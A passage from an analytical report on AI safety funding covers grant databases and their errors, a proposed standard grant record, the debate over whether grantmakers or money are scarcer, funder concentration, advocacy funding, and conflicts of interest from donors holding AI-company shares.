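Readers soon found that the site listed some recipients twice under slightly different names. It had entries for both "Centre for Effective Altruism" and "Center for Effective Altruism", and for the Against Malaria Foundation with and without its initials. Such duplicates don't change the overall total, but they make the recipient's funding look smaller than it is. Many cause labels were also wrong in search results, which Weinberg attributed to a display error and fixed.

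Weinberg called keeping OpenBook current "the hard part" when someone asked who would do it. She could write scripts to read the spreadsheets that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy released, but she had to copy other funders' grants by hand. She didn't want to spend more than about three hours a month on the upkeep.

Foerster (2026) launched the EA Grants Database on 8 February. A script collects data from funders' own lists in seconds, which avoids most manual copying. The site includes only funders whose lists seem likely to last.

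Less than 13 hours later, a reader noticed that the site showed no Coefficient grants after September, although Coefficient's farm animal fund listed newer ones. Foerster fixed this within three hours. Until then, anyone using the site to total Coefficient's 2025 grants could have missed several months, including the $36.6 million that Redwood received in November. Three days after the launch, another reader noticed that the smallest "grants" looked like parsing errors, where the script had misread something else on a page as a grant. Foerster also fixed those within three hours.

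Someone found each error by comparing the site with what they knew about the funders. A maintainer could make some of the same checks after every update by looking at each funder's newest grant, reading the smallest and largest entries, and comparing the number of grants with the funder's own list. These checks take minutes, but they need to continue for as long as the site runs because funders redesign their websites.

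A script also can't recover a list that a funder has deleted, so an aggregator should save a dated copy of its data at each update. Comparing these copies would also show when funders revise old entries.

### Digests of funders

A digest describes funders instead of individual grants. Manifund's bulletin reports how many staff funders have and whether they are accepting applications, in addition to the yearly totals used in earlier sections. Its footnotes matter as much as its table because readers can use them to replace a guess when a better number appears.

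AISafety.com, a site that depends heavily on volunteers, keeps another database of funders. Its organisers also launched a newsletter for people seeking funding, which they announced in *New AI safety funding newsletter*. They expected to send about two issues a month, covering new opportunities and those about to close. The newsletter will be more useful to applicants than a list of last year's grants, but it will be of very little use for estimating annual funding.

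### Platforms with open applications

Proposals on Manifund are public before anyone funds them, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant its regrantors make. By June 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. Each entry lists the month, regrantor, project and amount, and many regrantors explain their decisions on the project's page.

Some of the explanations include details that a database would normally leave out but that could help a donor decide whether to copy a grant. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000 to the research group Forethought, wrote that he had asked it to apply. Lauren Mangla disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone Infrastructure, to which she gave $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn wrote that Lightcone fell outside the kind of work he had meant to fund.

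Even data this detailed can be misread. Manifund lists 146 grants, worth about $2.0 million, under "2025", but the label refers to a funding cycle from April 2025 to June 2026. Regrantors made 47 of the grants, worth roughly $840,000, in 2026, so anyone who read the label as a calendar year would put about 42% of the money in the wrong year. The list also includes grants for organ donation and animal welfare, so not all of it is AI safety funding.

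Lists of past grants don't show who needs money now. The founders of grantmaking.ai want to show this through a public profile for every organisation, project and independent researcher in the field. They start each profile from public sources, and its subject can then add their runway, fundraising goals and the status of applications to other funders. Reviewers can add opinions and endorsements.

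*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced the opening of the platform's first funding round on 29 June. Anton Makiievskyi put up $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and Manifund handles the payments, according to its *grantmaking.ai* page. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to distribute, leaving $900,000 that could pay for 18 to 180 grants. Applicants had two weeks to qualify for priority review, and the organisers aimed to decide on all applications by 28 July.

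Applications are mostly public, but applicants can hide some sensitive details, and funders can ask for access to reviewers' private comments. Applicants agreed to update their page if they received other money during the round, and those who won a grant also promised short public updates every quarter. These conditions address the main weakness of self-reported data, that people have a reason to publish a funding gap but little reason to announce that they have closed it. After a project ends, however, no one has to keep its profile current.

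The organisers don't appear to have published the round's results by early December 2026, four months after the target date for decisions. So there is no evidence yet on whether the platform met its deadline or whether public comments changed any decisions. Its three reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, are also Manifund regrantors, so the platform may let outsiders see more of the process without adding many new people to it.

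### Reasons to withhold information

Open Philanthropy did not publish some grants because opponents could use the information to prepare against a group working on a contentious issue. It left out others because the recipients lived in countries whose governments had targeted people running charitable projects. Both are good reasons to withhold a name. The political risk may end with the campaign, in which case the grant can be published then, but a person at risk from their own government may need permanent secrecy.

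Secrecy can itself create political problems. Kavate writes that the Sea Change Foundation, a climate funder, featured prominently in a Republican conspiracy theory partly because it had been so secretive. AI policy groups could face the same problem if journalists discover a large grant that the funder chose not to list.

Publishing grant data can compromise recipients' privacy. For example, a grant for a career change can reveal that someone plans to leave their job. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming individuals on most new grant pages and removed some names from old ones, but still published the amounts and areas of work. The LTFF similarly included $1.41 million for 52 unnamed grantees in its totals. Omitting names keeps the annual flow correct, but readers can't check for double counting. A total that covers only one or two people may also still identify them, so funders should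 combine small groups.

Rejected applicants have a stronger claim to privacy than funded ones, because publication could harm them without bringing them any money. One grantmaker declined to name unsuccessful applicants without asking them, and suggested adding a consent checkbox to future forms. The grantmaker also offered public feedback to any applicant who asked for it in the comments. Funders can publish the number of rejections and the common reasons for them without naming anyone.

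A grantmaker who thinks a founder manages people badly probably won't say so publicly. If the warning stays private, another funder may repeat the same research or make the same mistake. Sharing it only among funders, as grantmaking.ai does with private comments, is a reasonable compromise, but the founder then can't correct an error that could affect several applications.

Shared opinions can also lead to herding, where reviewers follow the first few comments or a well-known name. A reader of Brooks's announcement proposed that reviewers record their views privately before seeing anyone else's. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round. Recording the first scores would take little effort, and comparing them with the final ones would show how far reviewers had influenced each other.

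Staff time is a good argument against long write-ups but a weak one against short entries. Manifund's summer table listed 226 Coefficient grants for 2025. At ten minutes each, entering them would take about 38 hours, or one working week a year.

Rice lists the "giver's dilemma" among the problems that donors think about. Suppose two donors both want a laboratory to get the $200,000 it needs, but each would prefer the other to pay so that they can fund something else. If they learn of each other's interest, both may hold back, leaving the laboratory with nothing. If they don't, both may pay, and the laboratory gets twice what it needed.

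Publishing a grant only after it is final prevents donors from relying on an expression of interest, but it doesn't help two donors who are deciding at the same time. In a comment on Brooks's announcement, a volunteer on AI safety projects suggested conditional pledges, which take effect only if total pledges reach a stated amount. The volunteer had a full-time job and no use for $5,000, but would leave the job for safety research if donors together pledged enough. Brooks advised asking for the minimum that would make this possible, such as $30,000 for six months. That works when one funder can pay the whole amount, but larger projects would need conditional pledges, which the platform did not offer in July 2026.

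### A minimum record

A grant record can be useful without sensitive opinions or long explanations. 360Giving, a British charity, maintains an open standard for publishing grants. Its *Reference* requires ten fields in every record: an identifier, a title, a description, a currency, an amount, an award date, and the name and identifier of both funder and recipient. The UK government has adopted the standard for its own grants, and its *Data standard for grant making* mentions more than 50 further fields that can add context.

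The table proposes a record for one AI safety grant and compares it with 360Giving's main grants sheet.

| Field | In 360Giving | What it makes computable |
|---|---|---|
| Grant identifier | Required | Removal of repeats between lists |
| Payer and recipient, with identifiers | Required | Each payer's share of funding, and each recipient's total |
| Original donor | No column | Largest funder's share and concentration index |
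| Grantmaker that recommended it | No column | Money moved per grantmaker, if staff numbers are known |
| Amount promised, currency and award date | Required | Annual flow, counted by commitment |
| Start date and length | Optional | Annual flow, spread over the grant's term |
| Amount paid, and date of last update | Optional | Disbursement so far |
| Purpose, and share meant for AI safety | Description required, no column for the share | Totals under a narrow or wide definition |
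| Amount the recipient may regrant | Optional code for the type of regranting, no amount | Correction for double counting |
| Application date | No column | Time to decision |

Identifiers would have prevented OpenBook's duplicate recipients. 360Giving gives the example of the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds. People recognise that its full name and its initials refer to the same organisation, but a computer doesn't. For individuals, the standard calls for anonymous identifiers, so a database can link two grants to the same person without naming them.

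360Giving's required fields are enough to calculate how much funders commit each year, but not to spread a grant over its term. Start date and length should therefore be compulsory for AI safety grants, because a few long grants can distort a year's total. The standard lets publishers add their own columns, so a funder could include these fields without designing a new format.

The regranting field would help analysts avoid a common problem, counting the same money twice. FAR.AI, a research organisation, finances a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page. If Open Philanthropy's record marked that money as intended for regranting, an analyst would know how much to subtract. Good Ventures' entry for BlueDot gives the grant's amount and length, but not how much of the money BlueDot may regrant.

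A second record would cover the organisation's finances. 360Giving describes grants, so its main sheet has no columns for these fields.

| Field | What it makes computable | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash that the organisation is free to spend | Runway, with the next field | Funders, or the public in broad bands |
| Net monthly spending, now and planned | Runway at the present size and after hiring | Funders, or the public in broad bands |
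| Income expected in the next 12 months | Room for more funding | Funders |
| Budget at two or three levels, with the work each would add | Room for more funding, once a donor judges which work meets the bar | Public |
| Pending applications, with amounts and decision dates | The chance that another donor will fill the gap | Funders |
| Date of last update | Whether the other figures are still usable | Public |

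Reporting runway in broad bands, such as "6 to 12 months", would help donors find organisations that may need funding without revealing an organisation's bank balance to competitors or nervous staff. Organisations should update the record every quarter, and a platform could hide a profile's funding gap if nobody has confirmed it for six months.

Records of successful grants leave out failed applicants, so calculating an acceptance rate also requires the number of applications in each funding round. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that the Alignment Project had received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and selected a first 60 grantees. About 7.5% of applicants had therefore succeeded, which is the relevant rate for someone deciding whether to write a first proposal. Shortlisted applicants preparing a full application can instead use the 59% success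 rate among those on the shortlist.

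## Whether money or good uses for it are scarcer

In 2026 several people who worked for AI safety funders argued that the field lacked grantmakers more than money. Muehlhauser, who was recruiting for Coefficient Giving in May, wrote that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. If he is right, an extra donation does little until someone has time to direct it, and a good researcher might achieve more as a grantmaker.

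A shortage of grantmakers is easy to confuse with a shortage of good projects, because both leave money unspent. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Aaron Scher described four situations a field could be in.

| | Little money | A lot of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Grantmakers matter because they choose who gets the money, but the field may not need many | A few grantmakers could fund most applicants, though more would help to avoid harmful projects |
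| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers should raise money or do safety work themselves | More grantmakers help only if they can create strong projects |

Scher thought AI safety had a lot of money and few strong applicants. But grantmakers who describe a queue of good proposals that nobody has time to read imply there are many strong applicants.

### What happened when Coefficient hired

The best-known evidence comes from Coefficient's technical safety team. The team tripled its staff in 2025, reaching three grant investigators by late November, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The CEO later put the totals at $46 million and $157 million in a letter. The team judged that its impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

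The larger team would have had to share the same $40 million if the budget had been the limit, or fund worse projects if good ones had been scarce. Under the logarithmic formula from earlier, multiplying spending by 3.5 cuts the value of the next dollar to 29% of what it was. So if impact per dollar really held steady, either the team had been missing many grants as good as the ones it made, or the number of good opportunities had grown very fast.

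Both may have happened. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that the organisation was slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety work more valuable, and reports that many more qualified researchers had become interested in safety. Hiring therefore can't explain all of the growth.

The judgement about impact is weak evidence too. It came from the people who chose the grants and were recruiting at the time, and most of the research was too recent to assess. A fair test would compare staff's scores for each grant before approval with an outsider's scores for the results two years later.

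Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back its grantmaking. But he said that when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

Hiring explains less of the growth in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, slightly more than the $351 million it committed to the same areas in all of 2025. By then it had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved the $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation.

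Coefficient also made much larger grants, which save staff time because a $70 million grant doesn't take 70 times as long to investigate as a $1 million one. Its grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI came to about $300 million, or 30% of the $1 billion it expected to commit in 2026. A funder can therefore greatly ease a staff shortage without hiring. Even after these changes, Coefficient called staff time the main limit on its impact.

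### How many grantmakers there are

Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He had just left Coefficient for the Astralis Foundation. He called the figure a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes, and thought including programme leaders, advisers and similar roles would raise it to 70 to 90. The table divides the totals from earlier sections by three of these headcounts.

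| Number of grantmakers | Money per grantmaker, 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $19 million | $49–62 million |
| 60 | $9 million | $24–31 million |
| 90 | $6 million | $16–21 million |

Muehlhauser's estimate that a new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year is plausible given these averages. He thought even $100 million was possible. But an average doesn't show what one more grantmaker would add, because the existing staff might have made the same grants.

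Money has grown faster than staff. Hazell calculated from old versions of Coefficient's team page that its programme staff working on catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26–36% a year. Coefficient's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course to almost triple in 2026.

Hazell's account of his own work is better evidence of a shortage. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly, though some might have turned out to be poor if someone had. Coefficient also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

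Most of the people who make this argument have a reason to want more grantmakers, so they are not independent sources, though they may still be right. Hazell was encouraging readers to apply for such jobs. An earlier recruiting post from Open Philanthropy, *New roles on my team*, said much the same about its technical grants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says there aren't enough grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours depends largely on grants. Todd had less at stake when he wrote in December 2024 that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical non-profits, partly because it had struggled to hire.

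### Why good organisations still lack money

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), could not reconcile the shortage with what he saw. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's temporary evaluators spend a month or two on a round and direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

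Another reader, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser didn't discuss individual groups, but gave the four general reasons described earlier and suggested that outsiders sometimes haven't yet heard about a large new grant. Each reason implies a different shortage and would need different data to confirm it.

| Why a good group lacks money | What is scarce | Data that would settle it |
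|---|---|---|
| It wants funders besides Coefficient | Other donors' money | Each funder's share of its income, and any limit the group sets |
| The extra work is below Coefficient's bar | Good enough uses for money | Scores and descriptions of narrowly rejected grants |
| Its needs have grown since its last grant | Grantmakers' time | Date of the last review, and the current gap |
| Its renewal is waiting for review | Grantmakers' time | Number, size and waiting time of pending renewals |
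| Coefficient has approved a grant that outsiders don't know about | Nothing | Approved grants awaiting publication |

Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason was. If most of these groups are waiting for a review, Coefficient needs staff. If most want other supporters, a new donor could help them immediately, but a new grantmaker at Coefficient would do little for them.

Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient was already happy to fund many of SFF's recipients generously. He knew something that made him doubtful about some others, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently. The two funders could check by comparing what their grantees achieved over the next two years, especially groups that only one of them had supported.

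He also expected new staff on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, while SFF mostly responds to applications. That partly answers Alexander's question, because even good quick reviews could leave gaps for which nobody has applied. But it doesn't explain why Coefficient couldn't use temporary evaluators for ordinary applications. One reader noted that funders in other fields commonly use part-time outside reviewers for this.

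Readers also found it odd that an employer with so many applicants could be short of staff. Coefficient had extended its deadline because it had too few applications, but a rejected applicant later posted an email saying that more than 1,500 people had applied for its grantmaker and generalist roles. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring rounds often end with too few people above the hiring standard. He added that some recent graduates had done very well, but the team could take on only so many beginners without more experienced managers. Robi Rahman replied that Coefficient should then hire more managers.

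The number of applicants can't settle this argument. Coefficient could publish how many people passed each stage, how many turned down offers, and how well its test scores predicted performance. If people who only just passed performed as well as the top scorers, it could probably lower its standard safely.

### Is one grantmaker for 28 workers too few?

Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's regrantors, tested the claim with a rough calculation. He extrapolated McAleese's counts to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and assumed 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker covers about three organisations. Abramovitch expected that a grantmaker could handle more, particularly since many grants are renewals.

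The ratio of workers to grantmakers is uncertain. It would be 47 if there were 30 grantmakers and 16 if there were 90. Some workers also don't need grants because companies or governments employ them. Removing the 373 company safety staff in Olson's count would lower Abramovitch's ratio from 28 to about 21.

A Coefficient grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, thought 1,400 was too low and preferred to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if funded. Abramovitch objected that almost anyone might count as a potential worker. He added that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, some grantmakers should leave and do the work themselves.

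Neither ratio shows how busy grantmakers are, because some grants take much longer than others. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,200 hours a year for grants, after spending a third of their time on other duties, as Hazell did. They could handle 60 renewals a year at 20 hours each, but only three new organisations if finding a founder and helping to start each one takes 400 hours. The same staff could be more than enough for renewals and far too few for starting organisations. Data on hours per grant, listed separately for renewals, new applications and new organisations, would be much more informative than a headcount.

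### Quicker reviews and shared reviews

A reader named Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't review grants less thoroughly instead of hiring. The answer depends on how much harm a bad grant does. In the next table, a grantmaker with 1,200 hours can review 15 grants carefully, of which 80% succeed, or 60 grants lightly, of which 60% succeed. All grants are the same size, and each success is worth one unit.

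| Harm from each failed grant | Careful reviews | Light reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 units | 36 units |
| 1 unit | 9 units | 12 units |
| 2 units | 6 units | −12 units |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people disagree. Light reviews are much better if a failed grant only wastes money, and much worse if failures do serious damage. Light reviews also cost more in total because the grantmaker funds four times as many grants. With money for only 15 grants, they would produce nine successes instead of 12.

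A grant that speeds up dangerous technology or discredits a policy campaign can do serious harm, more than its size suggests. One reader thought Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, though people who think OpenAI has been good for safety would disagree.

Hazell replied to Buhl in June that funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. Coefficient confirmed in a September post that it had shortened its investigations. If grants it approved under the quicker process turn out as well as earlier ones of the same type, the old process was too slow.

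Funders could also avoid repeating each other's work. Another reader, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each organisation. If 100 organisations each apply to two funders, and each funder spends 40 hours on each application, sharing one review of each organisation would save up to 4,000 hours, which is more than three years of one grantmaker's time in the example above.

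Lightcone Commons already works this way and has decided its first round. Sharing has limits, because organisations tell funders some things in confidence and a single mistaken review could cause a group to lose several grants. Funders would need to publish how many applications had been reviewed by more than one of them to find out how much time they could save.

### Can grantmakers create good projects?

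Scher thought the value of new grantmakers depended mainly on whether active grantmaking works. He expected it to be very hard and had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with it so far, including large new organisations whose founders came from outside the team's usual networks, but gave no list.

Hazell's best public example is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. According to MATS, more than 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. This is a good argument for small early grants, but it is little evidence that a grantmaker can choose a gap and recruit a stranger to fill it, because students had the idea for the programme. Hazell wrote that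 many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe publicly.

A funder could publish a list of every organisation it tried to start in a given year, with the hours its staff spent on each, whether it found a founder, and how much other funders later gave. The list would need to include failed searches, because outsiders can't judge from successes alone whether the time was well spent.

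Coefficient Giving clearly thinks founders are scarce. In September 2026 it opened *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. In its post that month, it also said there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Muehlhauser accepts that the supply of founders is another limit, but argues that grantmakers can find more by searching for longer. Buhl, who had worked with a start-up incubator, doubted this. In Buhl's experience, founding one organisation yourself is usually more effective than getting other people to found a couple.

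Extra money can still be useful in a field with few founders. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a mid-2026 post by an adviser to AI safety donors, estimated that philanthropists would give about $1.6 billion to AI safety non-profits in 2026. The adviser thought the field was spending too little and still had excellent opportunities for more donations. The post also estimated that donors would eventually have more than $100 billion available, but that supporting the non-profits until AI far surpasses humans would cost only about $7 billion in today's money.

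The $7 billion comes from assuming that spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows by a factor of 1.6 annually, while donors' investments double every year:

cost today = 1.5 ÷ (ln 2 − ln 1.6) = $6.7 billion

The assumption that investments double every year is extraordinary. If they grew by 20% a year instead, spending would grow faster than the investments, and five years of spending would total about $14 billion in today's money. That is a small part of $100 billion, so the conclusion still holds if donors honour their pledges and choose this field, though neither is certain.

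### Groups that the largest funder won't support

A field can have plenty of money in total while some groups in it can't get any. At the end of 2024, Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures, the field's main donor, had stopped supporting:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- research on digital sentience, meaning whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally
- organisations in the rationalist community, such as MIRI and Lightcone
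- outreach to secondary-school students.

Many think tanks outside the United States also took little or no money from Good Ventures, because they didn't want to appear to be under American influence. Todd guessed that groups in such categories had access to only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. That fits the higher bar he had estimated for them in his SFF round. SFF had planned to grant $5–15 million in that round and granted over $19 million, which he thought was still too little to fill the gaps.

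In October 2025 Coefficient said the gifts it could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It gave four reasons: Good Ventures turns down some outstanding grants, some groups need a wider mix of donors, other funders can correct Coefficient's mistakes, and the field needs more money.

The need for a wider mix of donors can produce a multiple of this size by itself. Suppose a policy group does two units of good per dollar, while Good Ventures' marginal grant elsewhere does one. The group won't take more than half its income from Good Ventures, so each outside dollar lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. The group does four units of good with the $2, and Good Ventures gives up one unit elsewhere, so the outside dollar produces a net gain of three units.

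The estimate is plausible but applies only to gifts that Coefficient selects. If a donor pays for something Good Ventures would have funded anyway, the gift mostly frees Good Ventures' money for its marginal grant, so the multiple is close to one. Coefficient was also trying to attract donors, and it published no list of gifts that would let readers check the figure.

Coefficient's argument that the field as a whole is underfunded is weaker. It put AI safety funding in 2024 at about one-twentieth of the $9–15 billion that philanthropists gave to climate work in 2023. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, several times McAleese's figure of $111 million. Even if the figures were comparable, the sizes of the two fields wouldn't show what the next dollar would achieve in either.

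Some of the gaps have since narrowed. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, although it judged the policy grants case by case. In 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, counting all causes. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million, with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. That gives non-American think tanks another place to apply. Todd's list is therefore a poor guide to who lacks money now. He had predicted that other donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

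The table uses the concentration index from earlier to show how much the whole field has changed. It compares the 2025 grants that Manifund counted with its full list of expected grants for 2026 and the more cautious version of that list.

| | 2025 | 2026, full plans | 2026, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | $1.46 billion |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% | 68% |
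| Concentration index | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

If every funder carries out its plans, the field will go from the equivalent of fewer than two equal funders to three. On the cautious figures, that number will barely change. The table treats each grantmaker as a single source, although some of Coefficient's money comes from donors other than Good Ventures. Manifund's Trace database could show which recipients depend most on one direct funder, but tracing the original donors would require more information from funders.

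### Advocacy and research

Sophie Kim (2026), in *Stop donating to AI safety research*, argued that research has plenty of money while advocacy is badly underfunded. Research organisations such as FAR.AI and MATS each received tens of millions of dollars in 2025. The group she identified as the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000 on lobbying that year, while the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government.

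Her explanation is convincing. Private foundations, most donor-advised funds and companies' donation-matching schemes rarely or never support 501(c)(4) groups, and large funders worry about their reputations when the work is political. Individual donors face fewer of these limits. An advocacy group can therefore be short of money even if many grantmakers have time to read its proposal.

However, the figures exaggerate the gap. Kim compared one safety group with an entire industry, which lobbies on many issues besides safety. She also found only three policy grants among 158 on a Coefficient list for 2025, but a reader named at least five more, each over $1 million. Kim accepted that searching for the word "policy" was a poor method, but noted that all the recipients seemed to be 501(c)(3) charities. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action in 2026 was about 130 times the $310,000 in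 her comparison, so at least one advocacy group now has a large budget.

Michael Dickens replied that the important difference was between research and advocacy, not between tax categories. He thought almost all the advocacy charities he had named were short of money too, because few big funders like advocacy. Another post, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, blames the closure of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, on the group's hiring mistakes and on funders who set a higher bar for advocacy than for research.

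Not every advocacy group is short of money. In an October 2025 reply to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, the donor adviser Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that one of them, AIPN, seemed to have funding for most of 2026, though he still thought more money would help it. ControlAI, another group on Kim's list, accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more. Published runways and budgets, unlike lobbying totals, would show which of these groups need money.

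US tax law favors gifts to charities over gifts to advocacy groups, because only gifts to charities are deductible. In Kim's example, a donor with an income of $5 million gives a charity $1 million and saves $341,250 in federal tax. The donor could give an advocacy group $658,750 at the same personal cost, so advocacy would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. If Todd's estimate of a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher still held for advocacy, advocacy would just meet that threshold at the low end of the range.

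### Money from people who own AI companies

As more of the field's money comes from AI company shares, some people worry that donors will favour work the companies like. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that groups doing safety testing and alignment research could receive large sums, while groups such as PauseAI, which want to halt AI development, are unlikely to get much. The article quotes a forum user who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

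The most direct conflict of interest involves groups that check the companies' work. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy there, wrote that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations for the non-profits likely to do the reviewing. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post from March 2026, also raises the problem of a company's workforce becoming the main funder of the organisations meant to oversee it.

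This can happen even if donors are sincere, because people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build at all are less likely to work for an AI company or hold its shares. One critic, commenting on the donor adviser's post, first wrote that Anthropic's shareholders thought speeding up AI was a good idea. The critic later withdrew that wording and argued instead that the biggest Anthropic donors are too optimistic about making AI safe without a pause, so they will probably fund technical research rather than campaigns for a pause.

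Another reader replied that Anthropic's leaders seem to prefer somewhat slower progress. The company has written that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. The critic answered that Anthropic's behaviour didn't match. Anthropic has funded Public First Action, and some of its employees have donated to candidates who support AI regulation, so the money already supports more than research. Funding a group that wants to stop Anthropic's own work would be a much harder test, and neither example involves such a group.

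Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and strong critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic employees spent their money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. Employees' knowledge could help them choose good technical research to fund, but it doesn't make them suitable funders for an organisation that judges whether their employer is behaving safely.

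It is hard to show that a donor's shares influenced a grant. PauseAI US's director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. But a funder with no shares might also reject PauseAI because it thinks a pause is unrealistic or unwise. Researchers could compare how donors with and without AI shares treat similar applications from groups critical of AI companies, but they would need data on rejected applications, each grant's original donor and that donor's investments, most of which is private.

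Recipients can protect their impartiality by refusing some donors. METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down donations both to stay impartial and to be seen that way. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policies on donations from employees of these companies when Transformer reported in March 2026.

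A stricter policy would be expensive. The OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI shares. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, though Moskovitz and Tuna have since moved their stake to a non-profit. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that both men's wealth still depends heavily on AI. A group that refused money from all these donors would give up grants from Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and SFF, which make up 71% of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. It would have to compete for the remaining $540 million or so, some of which may also come from people who own AI shares.

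## How donors, organisations and workers act on forecasts

A funding forecast can change what people do before the money arrives. If grants are expected to be much larger next year, a donor may want to give sooner and a laboratory may want to recruit early. Someone who works in finance in order to donate might do more good by joining the field. They would all lose something if the forecast were wrong, but some could recover much more easily than others.

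### Giving before the new money arrives

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), written almost a year before Anthropic listed, Jeff Kaufman argued for giving early. He usually donates half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more. Anthropic was reportedly worth about $300 billion, and a prediction market gave a median listing date of June 2027. Kaufman expected many of its employees to support the causes he cared about. He had run a biosecurity project and knew that expanding takes time, so he thought charities might soon have more money than they could use well. Gifts that helped them grow beforehand would be especially valuable.

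In his example, other people give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 to add.

| | Charity's total this year | Charity's total next year |
|---|---|---|
| He gives $100,000 each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |
| He gives all $200,000 this year | $1.2 million | $10 million |

The two plans differ only in when he gives the second $100,000. This year it would raise the charity's total funding from all donors by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million. Next year it would raise that total by 1%, from $10 million to $10.1 million. If value grows with the logarithm of spending, the $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as it would next year.

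The tenfold increase was only an illustration. One reader estimated that all funding related to effective altruism was about $900 million a year. A tenfold rise across the movement would therefore have required $9 billion in 2026, or 3% of Anthropic's value at the time.

Kaufman was right about the direction of AI safety funding. Manifund's figures imply that funding will be 2.6 to 3.3 times as high in 2026 as in 2025, depending on how cautiously one reads funders' plans. Under the logarithmic formula, a dollar given in 2026 does about a third as much good as one given in 2025. But the largest part of the increase came from Coefficient Giving, before most Anthropic employees could sell many shares.

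### Reasons to wait

The new money could arrive late. Anthropic listed seven months before the market's median date, but lock-ups will delay many employees' donations until spring 2027. One of Kaufman's readers noted that few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall. A donor who empties their savings this year can't help if funding is also short next year. In a later post, *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman favoured continuing to draw down savings and stopping retirement contributions, but not giving so much that his family would be destitute if he was wrong.

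If none of the expected money goes to an advocacy group such as PauseAI, Kaufman's argument gives that group's donors no reason to hurry. In *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, Kim instead concludes from the same forecast that donors should change where they give.

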